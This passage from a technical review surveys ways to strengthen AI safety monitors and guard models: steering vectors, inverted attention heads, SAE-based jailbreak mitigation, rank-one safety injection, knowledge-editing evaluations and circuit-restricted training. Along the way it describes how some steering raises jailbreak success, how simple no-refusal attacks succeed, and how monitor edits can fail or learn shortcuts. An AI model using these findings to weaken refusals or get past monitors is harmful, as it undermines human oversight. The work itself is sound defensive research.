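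Testing every head by generating answers would be slow, so Torop and colleagues looked at how later heads react. They steered one head while the model read a question, then measured the change in the detection score of each later head that also detects the concept well:

κ(α) = average change in the later head's score / standard deviation of that score without steering

If steering lowers a later head's score by 0.3 on average, and the score normally has a standard deviation of 1.5, then κ is −0.2. The researchers computed κ for a range of α, took the slope of κ against α, and averaged the slopes over the later heads. A positive average means those heads respond as if the concept were present, and a negative average means they respond as if it were absent, even though the steered head gives a higher reading.

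This average separated 45 inverted vectors from 45 regular ones with an AUC of 0.91. Classifying by its sign alone was correct for 82% of them. The vectors were chosen for their strong effects, so ordinary heads may be harder to classify.

Torop and colleagues then reversed the sign for every head with a negative average before applying inference-time intervention. This improved the result in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. The 27 included all 20 experiments on Gemma 3 12B and Olmo 3 7B, and seven of the ten on Qwen. This suggests that inverted heads are common enough to matter in practice.

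A high AUC is a good reason to read a monitor's component, for instance with a probe, but not a sufficient reason to amplify it. In the two-part model, an inverted component has a negative D_C, so doubling it would lower the scores of harmful texts relative to harmless ones. An experimenter therefore has to measure how a small change to a component affects the final verdict on both harmful and harmless texts. Chu and colleagues' patching test did this for the detection heads as a group, but a group with a helpful overall effect can still contain inverted heads.

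Torop and colleagues added vectors to heads but did not scale the heads. Scaling a head enlarges everything it writes, including parts unrelated to μ, so some heads may respond differently to scaling than to an added vector.

### Side effects on safety

Steering a model for purposes unrelated to safety can also change how safe it is. Li, Fastowski and colleagues steered six chat models towards traits such as openness, self-awareness and sycophancy, then measured how often harmful requests succeeded (*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, 2026). Depending on the trait and the model, the success rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Most changes were below 15 points for plain requests but much larger when the researchers added a simple attack, such as an instruction not to apologise or refuse. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering towards self-awareness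 raised the success rate from 4% to 42% on plain requests, and to 80% with an attack.

A trait's effect on attack success was hard to predict from the trait's meaning. The cosine similarity between the trait's vector and the model's refusal direction, which measures how closely the two point the same way, was a better predictor. In five of the six models, the correlation between this similarity and the effect on attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the fitted line implies that a vector with 0.1 higher similarity lowers attack success by about 12.5 more points per unit of steering strength. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, showed no such relationship.

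Steering also affected false refusals, which fell with a vector pointing away from refusal and rose sharply with one pointing towards it. Here too, steering changed the general readiness to refuse.

Li and colleagues next removed the overlap by subtracting from each vector v its component along the refusal direction r, which has length one:

v′ = v − (v·r) r

In the five larger models, removing the steering vector's component along r reduced the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25%. Similarity to r therefore predicts the side effect much better than it explains it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, and that later layers may recreate the component they removed. Checking that an edit is at right angles to one known safety direction does not show that the edit is safe.

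*Steering Externalities* (2026) also reports that harmless steering can make attacks more successful, partly because it moves the activations of harmful prompts towards the region that harmless prompts usually occupy. This may also shift the scores of a probe that reads those activations, so developers who steer a monitored chatbot for any reason should retest the probe. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a broader risk, in which a vector built for one narrow behaviour produces harmful answers to unrelated prompts.

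### Predicting side effects before an edit

Knowing in advance which features will have wide side effects would help. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 SAE features in each of four models and measured their stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently a feature pushes the output in the same direction across texts. Collateral spread is how many later features it disturbs, relative to the size of its effect on the output.

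Duan tried to predict stability and the number of later features disturbed from properties that can be calculated without steering. These included crowding, which measures how closely a feature's direction resembles those of other features, and how strongly the direction would change the raw scores of possible next words if the model applied it directly. The rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.40 to 0.59 for stability and 0.38 to 0.63 for the number of features disturbed.

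A second test ranked features that the predictor had not seen and steered them on new texts. In GPT-2 small, the features that Duan's method rated cleanest were more stable than those it rated messiest (0.61 against 0.54) and had less collateral spread. They were also more stable than randomly chosen features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best-rated features had about a quarter less collateral spread but were not significantly more stable. In Pythia-70M, they were reliably better only in stability, and in Gemma-2-2B, they were better only in collateral spread, by a small margin.

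The most useful predictor also differed between models, so an engineer would have to refit the method for each monitor. Duan measured disturbance on Wikipedia text, not on safety decisions. The method could shorten a list of candidates, but it can't replace a test of false alarms.

### Choosing many features from matched prompts

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, report much better results than O'Brien and colleagues did. Instead of looking for features that are active during a refusal, they look for what a jailbreak changes. Their method, CC-Delta, works as follows:

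1. Take a harmful request on its own and the same request inside a jailbreak template.
2. Compare the SAE features on the tokens of the request itself, ignoring the tokens of the template.
3. Keep the features that shift consistently over about 2,000 such pairs, using a statistical test that corrects for the number of features tested.
4. When the model runs, move the highest-ranked features back by a multiple of their average shift.

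The edit is meant to make the model process a disguised request as it would the same request without the disguise. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing either the token matching or the statistical test from the selection step worsened the trade-off between safety and usefulness, and removing both made the model safe but largely useless.

Assogba and colleagues learned the features from five template attacks and tested four models on thirteen attacks. The tests included one template and six rewriting methods not used to select the features, as well as PAIR, which adapts its prompts to the model's responses. For each permitted loss of usefulness, they compared the methods at their safest settings. CC-Delta gave a better trade-off than ordinary steering vectors in all four models, and its advantage was particularly clear on unfamiliar attacks. Latent adversarial training reached higher maximum safety in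 three models, but it offers only one fixed setting.

The main drawback was a decline in instruction following, roughly proportional to the gain in safety. General knowledge declined less. Effective protection often required changing tens or hundreds of features, and Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier studies did poorly because they changed only a few.

These results weaken the case against steering, but they don't establish whether it helps a model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The usefulness score averages knowledge, instruction following and fluency, so it doesn't directly count refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. For any fixed setting, the whole edit is equivalent to adding one constant vector to the residual stream. Later layers can respond to that vector differently for different prompts, so discrimination could improve, but not necessarily.

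### Writing the safety direction into the weights

Rank-one safety injection makes steering permanent. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, calculate a safety direction ŝ from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, and then change every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W. For an input x, the edited matrix outputs Wx plus α(w̄·x)ŝ. The number w̄·x is the average of the entries in Wx and has no obvious connection with harm. The edit is therefore more like adding a steering vector whose length varies with the input than like amplifying a detector.

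Across nine chat models, the refusal rate for harmful instructions rose to between 92.7% and 100%. Most had little room to improve, but Yi-6B's refusal rate rose from 81.3% to 99.5%. The gains against jailbreaks were larger. On one set of adversarial prompts, the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. No model's MMLU score changed by more than 0.6 points.

The side effects are therefore far smaller than those of clamping a feature in Phi-3 Mini, but the tests of harmless prompts are not comparable. Abu Shairah and colleagues used 512 ordinary instructions, which few models would refuse as harmful, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used prompts that resemble attacks. Yi-6B failed to comply with about 2 of the 512 instructions before the edit and about 12 after it. Combined with the rise in refusals of harmful prompts, these counts would give an increase in d′ from about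 3.5 to 4.6, but an estimate based on two failures is very uncertain. The smallest Qwen model went from about 7 failures to 44. A test on difficult harmless prompts could show whether the edit has a similar effect on the larger models.

The same team also applied the edit to Dolphin models, whose developers had trained them to ignore safety. Like amplification, the method needed a usable signal to start from, and these models rarely refuse. The researchers therefore used a system prompt to make them refuse and calculated the direction from those runs. After the edit, they removed the prompt, and one model's rate of safe responses rose from 50% to 86%.

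### Steering only when a check flags the prompt

Much of the damage from steering occurs on prompts that didn't need it. Conditional steering avoids this by first checking whether to intervene. *ALTSTEER* (2026) summarises several versions. CAST checks for particular activation patterns before it steers, SafeSwitch uses a trained probe, and AdaSteer adjusts the strength to the prompt. AlphaSteer learns a vector that depends on the input, under a constraint meant to leave harmless prompts unaffected. The factors that Obidov and colleagues learned for attention heads also depend on the input.

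In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what such a check contributes. Their steering method switches off features that support the harmful answer the model has begun to write, and strengthens features that are active in refusals. They tested it on 900 harmful requests hidden inside plausible tasks, such as advice on running a crowdfunding campaign. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B-Base. The last column shows how much steering changed outputs on prompts it was not meant to affect.

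| Method | Harmful answers | Clear refusals | Collapsed outputs | MMLU-Pro | Unintended changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Random SAE features | 90.4% | 3.3% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 1.0% |
| Refusal features, following O'Brien and colleagues | 65.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% | 48.0% | 6.2% |
| REINS on every prompt | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 45.4% | 26.4% |
| REINS with a check | 26.7% | 62.7% | 2.3% | 49.9% | 0.1% |

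The check removed nearly all the unintended changes and kept nearly all the safety gain. Random features had almost no effect in this experiment, unlike in He and colleagues' experiment. This difference suggests that the effect of a random control depends heavily on how strong the intervention is.

Strengthening refusal features alone reduced harmful answers by 25 points without producing more refusals. Much of the apparent gain came from unusable outputs, which counting only harmful answers would have hidden. The test used a base model that seldom refuses, so there was little refusal behaviour to strengthen.

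Ding and colleagues built the check from the model's average SAE features over the prompt. They subtracted the average for harmless and general prompts from the average for harmful ones, kept the largest differences as a vector, and scored each new prompt by its cosine similarity to that vector. They set the threshold to catch as many harmful prompts as possible within a fixed limit on false positives. The check is a simple probe, so the system tells harmful prompts from harmless ones using a monitor that nobody has amplified.

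The check also kept false refusals close to their original level on safe prompts matched to the harmful ones by topic. This is encouraging, but differences in length and style may have made the harmful and safe prompts easier to tell apart. In the paper's example, the harmful prompt is a three-sentence story, while the matching safe prompt is a single plain question.

### From a chatbot's answers to a monitor's verdict

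Adding a steering vector to the activations that a linear probe takes as input is equivalent to moving the probe's threshold, as in the two-part model. Steering at an earlier layer can have other effects, because the layers in between transform the change before it reaches the probe.

Likewise, a vector added to a guard model just before it writes its verdict will mostly favour one label over the other. A vector added earlier might improve or worsen how the guard processes the text. CC-Delta suggests a reasonable experiment of this kind, which is to find the features that a jailbreak template changes inside the guard and reverse those changes. The vector would also have to come from the guard's own judgements of harm, because a refusal direction taken from a chatbot might only make the guard more likely to decline the task.

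Some of the side effects measured in chatbots matter less for a guard, which doesn't need to write fluent paragraphs or solve school mathematics problems. A guard does need to follow instructions when its policy is part of the prompt, and CC-Delta reduced that ability most. Because a guard gives each text a numerical score, researchers can plot the full curve of detections against false positives before and after an edit, and compare the two curves at a false-positive rate of 1%. The refusal rates in these studies don't allow that comparison.

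## Knowledge-editing evaluations

Knowledge editing changes a fact in a language model by altering a small part of its weights. Strengthening a monitor's circuit assumes that finding the components responsible for a behaviour shows where to edit, and researchers have used knowledge editing to test this assumption. The most common way of finding those components is almost useless for predicting where an edit will succeed, although the choice of components can affect how well the edit holds up later. Many edits that pass the standard tests fail on slightly different questions, and ordinary fine-tuning, when run properly, usually works better than specialised editing methods.

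### How ROME changes a fact

A GPT model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which can change the answer to "Paris". To find where the model recalls the fact, they used a form of activation patching called causal tracing:

1. Run the prompt normally and save the activations.
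2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" unlikely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activation at one token and one layer, and see how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

If the noise lowers the probability from 0.92 to almost zero and restoring one activation raises it to 0.40, the restoration has recovered about 43% of the loss. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLP layers had a much larger effect than attention (6.6 points against 1.6). Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

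ROME then treats one MLP weight matrix W as a memory of keys and values, as Santurkar and colleagues did when they rewrote a rule in an image classifier. The key k* is the vector that enters W at the end of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 random lead-ins. Gradient descent finds a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". The edit is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. For any input k, the edited layer outputs the old Wk plus Λ times the number k*ᵀC⁻¹k. When k is k*, the total is exactly v*. When k has little in common with k*, the number is close to zero and the output barely changes. In effect, the edit adds a steering vector whose strength depends on how closely the input resembles the chosen subject.

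### Three tests, and their equivalents for a monitor

Evaluators usually test whether an edit succeeds, whether it generalises to paraphrases and whether it leaves other facts alone, which they call locality. Each test has an equivalent for an edited monitor:

| Test | Edited fact | Edited monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The model places the Space Needle in Paris | The monitor flags the attack it had missed |
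| Generalisation | It gives the same answer to a reworded question | It flags the same request in other words or another jailbreak |
| Locality | Other Seattle landmarks stay in Seattle | Harmless texts that resemble the attack stay unflagged |

The locality test needs closely related examples. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) illustrates locality with an edit about Mexico's president and a question about the capital of France. Questions this distant from the edit rarely reveal damage. When Meng and colleagues used random unrelated facts, all seven methods they compared scored between 23% and 25%. For a harder test, they built the CounterFact dataset, which includes questions about similar subjects that share the original answer. Scores on those questions ranged from 5.5% to 75.4%.

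The table shows results for GPT-2 XL on CounterFact. Success and generalisation are the share of cases in which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Locality is the share in which, for a similar subject, it still gives the right answer a higher probability than the new one.

| Method | Success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
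| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The three methods have similar success scores but differ in locality. A monitor with a locality score like that of unrestricted fine-tuning would raise many false alarms on harmless texts that resemble the attack.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

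ROME's default layer comes from tracing results averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing also predicts the best layer to edit for each fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model in which ROME and its successor MEMIT make their edits within layers 4 to 9. Many of the facts had their strongest tracing effects outside those layers, yet editing within layers 4 to 9 still worked.

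The researchers then edited each fact at nine layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at that layer. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse on facts with a stronger tracing effect there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

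The contrast is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little where success varied more. Across four editing methods and five kinds of edit, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Fact amplification, one of the five kinds of edit, is the closest match to strengthening a circuit. Hase and colleagues raised the probability of a correct answer the model already gave, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain, instead of inserting a false one. Knowing where the model stored the fact hardly helped here either. However, the edits rewrote weights to produce the desired answer rather than multiplying an existing signal, so the result doesn't show that amplifying randomly chosen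 components would work as well.

Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, as in causal tracing, but even then it helped by only about 3 points. An experimenter who ranks a monitor's components by one kind of intervention should therefore not assume that the ranking applies to another.

Hase and colleagues offer an explanation for why an edit can work far from where the fact is stored. In their account, a transformer gathers information gradually over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what earlier or later layers contribute. They summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also note that rearranging a transformer's layers usually causes serious damage, which complicates this explanation because it suggests that the place where information enters matters.

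They respond to the suggestion that tracing is useless by crediting it with showing that the last token of the subject matters and with drawing attention to MLP layers. ROME works better on average at that token than at others. For a monitor, tracing might similarly narrow the search to a type of component or a position in the text, and experiments could then determine the exact layer. Editing methods already use tracing in much the same way. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes tracing as a step that identifies the layer to edit or merely motivates a fixed choice of layer.

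A successful edit is also weak evidence that the experimenter has found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe a case in which the evidence for one location looked strong, but the best possible edits at random locations worked as well as training the whole model. In Park and colleagues' experiment on past-tense attacks, scaling random heads achieved more than half of the gain. A test of circuit amplification therefore needs a control that tunes random components with the same effort.

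### When the choice of components did matter

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide but attribute this to what it measures. Tracing ranks components by their effect on the final answer, which favours the parts that extract a fact and put it into words over the earlier parts that look it up. If an edit changes only the extraction, the old fact remains in the model, and a different question may bring it out.

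The researchers tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read the athlete's sport from each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned the models to assign 16 or 64 athletes to the wrong sport, changing only the chosen components. Each method selected components with the same total number of weights.

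Editing the lookup layers made the new answer carry over to multiple-choice questions, where this method beat the others by more than 40 percentage points. The researchers then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited at the components found by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, while those edited at the lookup layers recovered about 20%. Probes could still predict the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited at the causal-tracing components.

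These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Edits at many locations can change an answer, but edits at fewer locations also change it in other formats and keep it changed. The corresponding difference in a guard model is between the components that detect harm and those that turn the detection into a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". *HypoLoop* (2026) makes a similar distinction between output-layer edits, which can shift a bias in the predictions, and internal edits, which can change how the model separates inputs. Developers who rank a guard's components by their effect on the verdict may therefore select ones that mostly move the decision threshold.

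But the advantage may be smaller for a monitor. When Guo and colleagues changed the answer for every athlete in one sport to "golf", most methods did about equally well. A monitor's task is more like this one than the first, because the monitor has to give the same verdict for a whole category of inputs.

### Later tests of localisation

Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, so in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted facts in places they had chosen. They continued training two models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text that included invented people's personal details. They divided the people into six groups and let the text about each group change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the editable weights.

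Current methods for removing knowledge scored well when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the information. When the researchers specified which weights to change, a simple training method erased the information thoroughly and resisted these attacks. Accurate localisation can therefore be very valuable. But the experiment was designed so that a correct location exists, and a monitor's knowledge of what is harmful may have no clear boundary.

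*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which researchers could accurately identify where they had injected information, but this did not predict which intervention would work better. The best choice of weights also depended on the training objective and the type of personal detail. The paper concludes that location is useful evidence but not enough to decide where to edit.

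Fine-tuning can also change a circuit. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B and recomputed the circuit for each task during training. The important components changed substantially, even in a task the model already did well, so a circuit found before training was a poor guide to the circuit afterwards. Attention components changed much more than MLP components. The researchers argue that localisation has looked successful largely because people tested it on factual knowledge, which depends mainly on MLP layers.

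Monitors may be a harder case, since the harm-detection circuits that Chu and colleagues found in chat models rely on attention heads to pick out harmful words. Amplifying these heads would not change which heads detect harm, but fine-tuning the monitor later might, and developers would then need to search for the circuit again.

### Effects on related facts

An edit should also change whatever follows from the new fact. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should also place it in France and leave it out of lists of Seattle's landmarks. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects, and edited models often miss them. Meng and colleagues found that ROME edits a fact in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a second edit. *Is Model Editing Built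 on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which edited models often failed questions that require several steps of reasoning.

A guard model might have the same problem. For example, an edit that makes it flag a request for bomb instructions might not make it flag a chatbot's answer containing those instructions. Developers would therefore need to test the edit on both requests and answers.

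Edits can also spread to facts that should stay the same, and the usual locality scores can miss this. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) reports that editors that do well on standard benchmarks show clear limitations on a test covering a wider range of neighbouring knowledge. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found that the scoring is part of the problem. They gave an unedited Llama 3 model 2,000 questions from a common locality test, and its answers matched the official ones on only about a third. A widely used score, the share of answer words the model predicts correctly given the earlier words of the correct answer, was 40.6% on questions the model could answer and 37.6% on those it could not. Because the two results are so close, the score is unlikely to show when an edit has damaged the model's knowledge.

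Researchers have proposed comparing the model's full output probabilities before and after the edit, without using reference answers. This is easy to do with a monitor because it already produces a score. Suppose an edit raises a harmless message's score from 0.05 to 0.45, and the threshold is 0.5. The verdict is still correct, so the false-alarm rate stays the same, but a slightly different message might now cross the threshold.

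### Realistic questions and many edits in a row

Earlier studies of knowledge editing had reported success rates of around 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to correct a Llama 2 chat model's wrong answers with six editing methods, making one edit at a time. The average success rate was 38.5% when they evaluated the edited models as they would any question-answering system. Success also fell sharply on the older benchmarks under the same evaluation, so most of the gap came from how the models were tested.

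Earlier evaluations fed the model the right answer word by word as it responded, so an early mistake could not affect the rest, and cut the response off at the length of the right answer. With ROME on Llama 3, a judge rated 95% of the shortened answers correct, but only 48% when the response continued until the model ended it. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated text or added false statements.

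These two problems affect a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, but a guard that gives only a one-word verdict mostly avoids them. Testing an edit with the exact prompt used to make it is a flaw for any monitor. Adding a task instruction before the question reduced one method's score from 99.8% to 41.2%, although ROME's fell only from 98.5% to 93.0%. Guard developers should therefore repeat their tests with different policy wording and surrounding conversation.

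Performance was much worse after many edits. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence, success averaged 9.3% across the methods and three models. FT-M, a simple form of fine-tuning, averaged 40.5%, and the others about 3%. But FT-M also damaged the models' other knowledge, with locality scores of 7%, 20% and 0.4%. In a smaller test with MEMIT, each new batch of edits undid part of the earlier ones.

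This collapse still occurs, but it varies by model. *ALOE* (2026) reports that ROME, MEMIT and another editor, MEND, lost almost all their success on CounterFact over a long series of edits to two Llama models. On Qwen3-8B the methods did not collapse, but ROME's locality was no higher than 0.20. Developers who strengthened a monitor's circuit a little after every new attack would be making a similar series of edits, so they would have to retest the old attacks each time as well as the latest one.

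### Edits that learn a shortcut

An edit may only tie a name to a new answer. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with negation. In one example, they edited a model to change the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother language from French to English, then asked it to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". It still answered "English". They applied nine editing methods to 2,000 facts from each of four datasets. With MEMIT on Llama 3, the model gave the new answer to 98% of ordinary questions from CounterFact and to 69% of negated ones, for which that answer was wrong.

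The failure was less severe on the Wiki-Counterfact dataset, where the edited Llama models gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of negated questions. Unedited language models also tend to overlook "not", which may account for some of the errors. A second test avoids this problem by asking the model whether the new fact is true or false. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, a Qwen model produced the new answer for 93% of the edits but labeled only 37% of the new statements true.

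Liu and colleagues compare these edits to adversarial attacks, which also look for the smallest change that produces a chosen output. Nothing in such a search favors a change that respects the meaning of the whole sentence. Strengthening a monitor's response to a few missed attacks could likewise make it react to their vocabulary. The equivalent of the negation test would use harmless texts with the same words, such as a safety notice explaining which chemicals people must not mix. Developers could also test a guard model in another format, for instance by having it label the statement "this request is harmful" true or false.

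### Fine-tuning run the ordinary way

Comparisons with fine-tuning had long favoured specialised editors, but Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that many of these comparisons used an unusual form of fine-tuning. Researchers trained the model on each fact until it had learned it and never returned to it, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole dataset several times. Switching to this procedure, with no other change, raised the success of FT-M on 1,000 facts in Llama 3 from 75.3% to 99.7%, and that of another method, AdaLoRA, from 3.8% to 90.5%. Training on several facts at once also reduced the damage to the model's general abilities.

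The researchers then chose which part of each model to train and compared the resulting method, LocFT-BF, with six specialised editors. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3 after 3,000 edits. AlphaEdit was developed from ROME and is designed to protect existing knowledge, and RLEdit trains a second network to predict the weight changes.

| Method | Success | Generalisation | General benchmarks |
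|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | n/a | n/a | 57.3% |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7% |
| RLEdit | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0% |

LocFT-BF had the highest success rate in all nine combinations of model and dataset, beating the next best method by 34 points on average. It generalised best in six of the nine but did badly on CounterFact with a Qwen model, where only 11.8% of edits carried over to other prompts. After 100,000 edits to a 72-billion-parameter model, 99.8% of the edits succeeded and 57.6% generalised, while the model's general ability score fell from 64.8% to 62.5%. These results are far beyond those of the specialised editors, but they show that fine-tuning can fix nearly every training example and still miss many variations.

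Yang and colleagues tried 160 locations in Llama 3, and training almost any of them made the edits succeed. Location affected the other two measures instead, which is not how tracing assumes it matters. Edits to early layers tended to generalise better and edits to later layers preserved more of the model's abilities, while training all the weights or several layers together disrupted those abilities. The best single location was about two-thirds of the way through Llama 3 but in an early layer of Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers found these locations by trial and error, partly on benchmarks that they used again in the final comparison, but the advantage held on datasets they had not used to choose the locations.

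An edit to a monitor's circuit should therefore have to beat fine-tuning that goes through all the examples repeatedly and updates a reasonably chosen layer. Santurkar and colleagues' edit beat fine-tuning in an image classifier, but they had only one to three examples to train on.

### From one fact to an open range of inputs

ROME uses the name of a fact's subject, such as the Space Needle, to determine which token should trigger the edit. A harmful request has no such fixed marker, because it may be spread over several sentences or depend on who is asking and what came before. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements by using the last token of the phrase that describes an action, and it edits a default layer instead of choosing one by causal tracing. This is possible for a short sentence about one action, but a request hidden in a story or spread over a conversation may contain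 no phrase that identifies it.

Fact editing also differs from monitor editing in the outputs it needs. The new answer might be "Paris" for one fact and "English" for another, so making one answer more likely everywhere would not fix them all. For a monitor, every missed attack needs the same correction, from "safe" to "unsafe", so an edit that raises every score could pass the tests of success and generalisation. Locality is therefore a more important test for monitors than for facts.

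Some of these failures may apply less directly to amplification. Most editors insert an association that the model did not have, which can create a new shortcut. Amplification strengthens an existing response, so it is more likely to exaggerate a shortcut that the monitor already has. It may also accumulate damage more slowly than a long series of rewrites, as long as developers adjust a single factor instead of adding new edits.

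The number of possible inputs is the hardest difference to overcome. An evaluator can write a reasonable set of paraphrases for one fact and list the neighbouring facts that should stay the same, but nobody can do this for everything a monitor may have to judge.

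## Training only the circuit, compared with ordinary fine-tuning

In chat models, circuit-restricted training, which updates only the circuit's weights, often works about as well as ordinary fine-tuning and does less damage elsewhere. Much of that advantage comes from changing few weights, whichever ones they are. In the study with the best control, training the circuit made models refuse more harmful requests than training random neurons did, but in mathematics it was no better than training random neurons. None of the experiments trained a monitor.

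### Why it might work

*Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier findings that fine-tuning often strengthens a circuit the model already has instead of creating a new one. One of the papers it cites, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), studied entity tracking, which means keeping track of what a text has said about each object. Another, by Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), studied indirect object identification, which means picking out the right name in a sentence. If ordinary training mostly strengthens one circuit, training that circuit alone should produce most of the gain and avoid some of the side effects.

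The evidence on refusal fits this account only partly. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for refusal circuits in models that had not yet had safety training. Llama-3-8B already refused 55% of a set of harmful requests, and switching off about 1% of its MLP neurons ended the refusals. Safety training therefore had an existing circuit to strengthen, but the circuit also changed during training. The overlap between circuits in successive saved versions of the model fell from 0.98 to 0.78, and the overlap with the original circuit fell to about 0.60.

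Those figures probably overstate the continuity, because each search started from the previous circuit. When the researchers ran independent searches on a single version of the model, the circuits overlapped by only 0.26. A model apparently contains many sets of neurons that can produce refusals, and circuit-restricted training updates one of them.

### How the training works

SafeEvo's method has three steps:

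1. Find the circuit. With the model's weights frozen, give each MLP neuron an on/off switch. Train the switches on 100 harmful requests so that the chosen neurons alone produce a refusal, the remaining neurons alone produce a harmful answer, and the chosen set stays small.
2. Freeze every weight outside the circuit.
3. Fine-tune the circuit in the ordinary way, for example on harmful requests paired with refusals.

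The last two steps use LoRA with a mask:

W′ = W + MBA

Here W is one of the model's weight matrices, and BA is LoRA's usual correction. M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each row of W that belongs to the circuit and a 0 for every other row. Multiplying BA by M sets the other rows of the correction to zero. If W has four rows and only the second belongs to the circuit, training can change only the second row. Replacing every 0 in M with a 1 gives ordinary LoRA.

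Unlike amplification, training can also change which inputs a component responds to, so it could in principle teach a circuit to recognise a disguised request that it used to miss. For the same reason, the circuit could learn a shortcut from the training examples.

Prakash and colleagues combine the two ideas. At points where a model's solution to a mathematics problem goes wrong, they search for attention heads and neurons that favour the right next word over the wrong one when their output is doubled. This search tests the effect of amplification directly, so it should avoid components that detect a concept but push the output the other way. The researchers then train the selected components instead of leaving them doubled. They don't report a score for the model with the components only doubled, which would have been a useful test of amplification.

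### Five comparisons

Three of the five studies concern refusal. SafeEvo trains models to refuse harmful requests in general. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, target one kind of harm at a time, and Park and colleagues fix models' weakness to harmful requests phrased in the past tense. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, remove hidden rules that an attacker planted and also try to preserve refusals while training a model to be more helpful. Prakash and colleagues study mathematical reasoning.

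| Study | What the training changed | Ordinary training on the same data? | Control with other components? | Test on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeEvo* | About 1% of MLP neurons or fewer | Yes | Random neurons | New plain requests, no jailbreaks |
| Kasliwal and colleagues | Under 5% of parameters | Yes, in the same type of weights | Lowest-ranked components | Jailbreaks, but none aimed at the edited model |
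| Park and colleagues | All weights, with 7 to 11 heads rescaled | Similar data, less tuning | One random set of heads | Two other kinds of attack |
| *SafeSeek* | 1% to 6% of parameters | Yes | None | The same triggers in other datasets |
| Prakash and colleagues | 0.17% to 1.59% of components | Yes, but LoRA had different data | None | New problems from the same benchmark |

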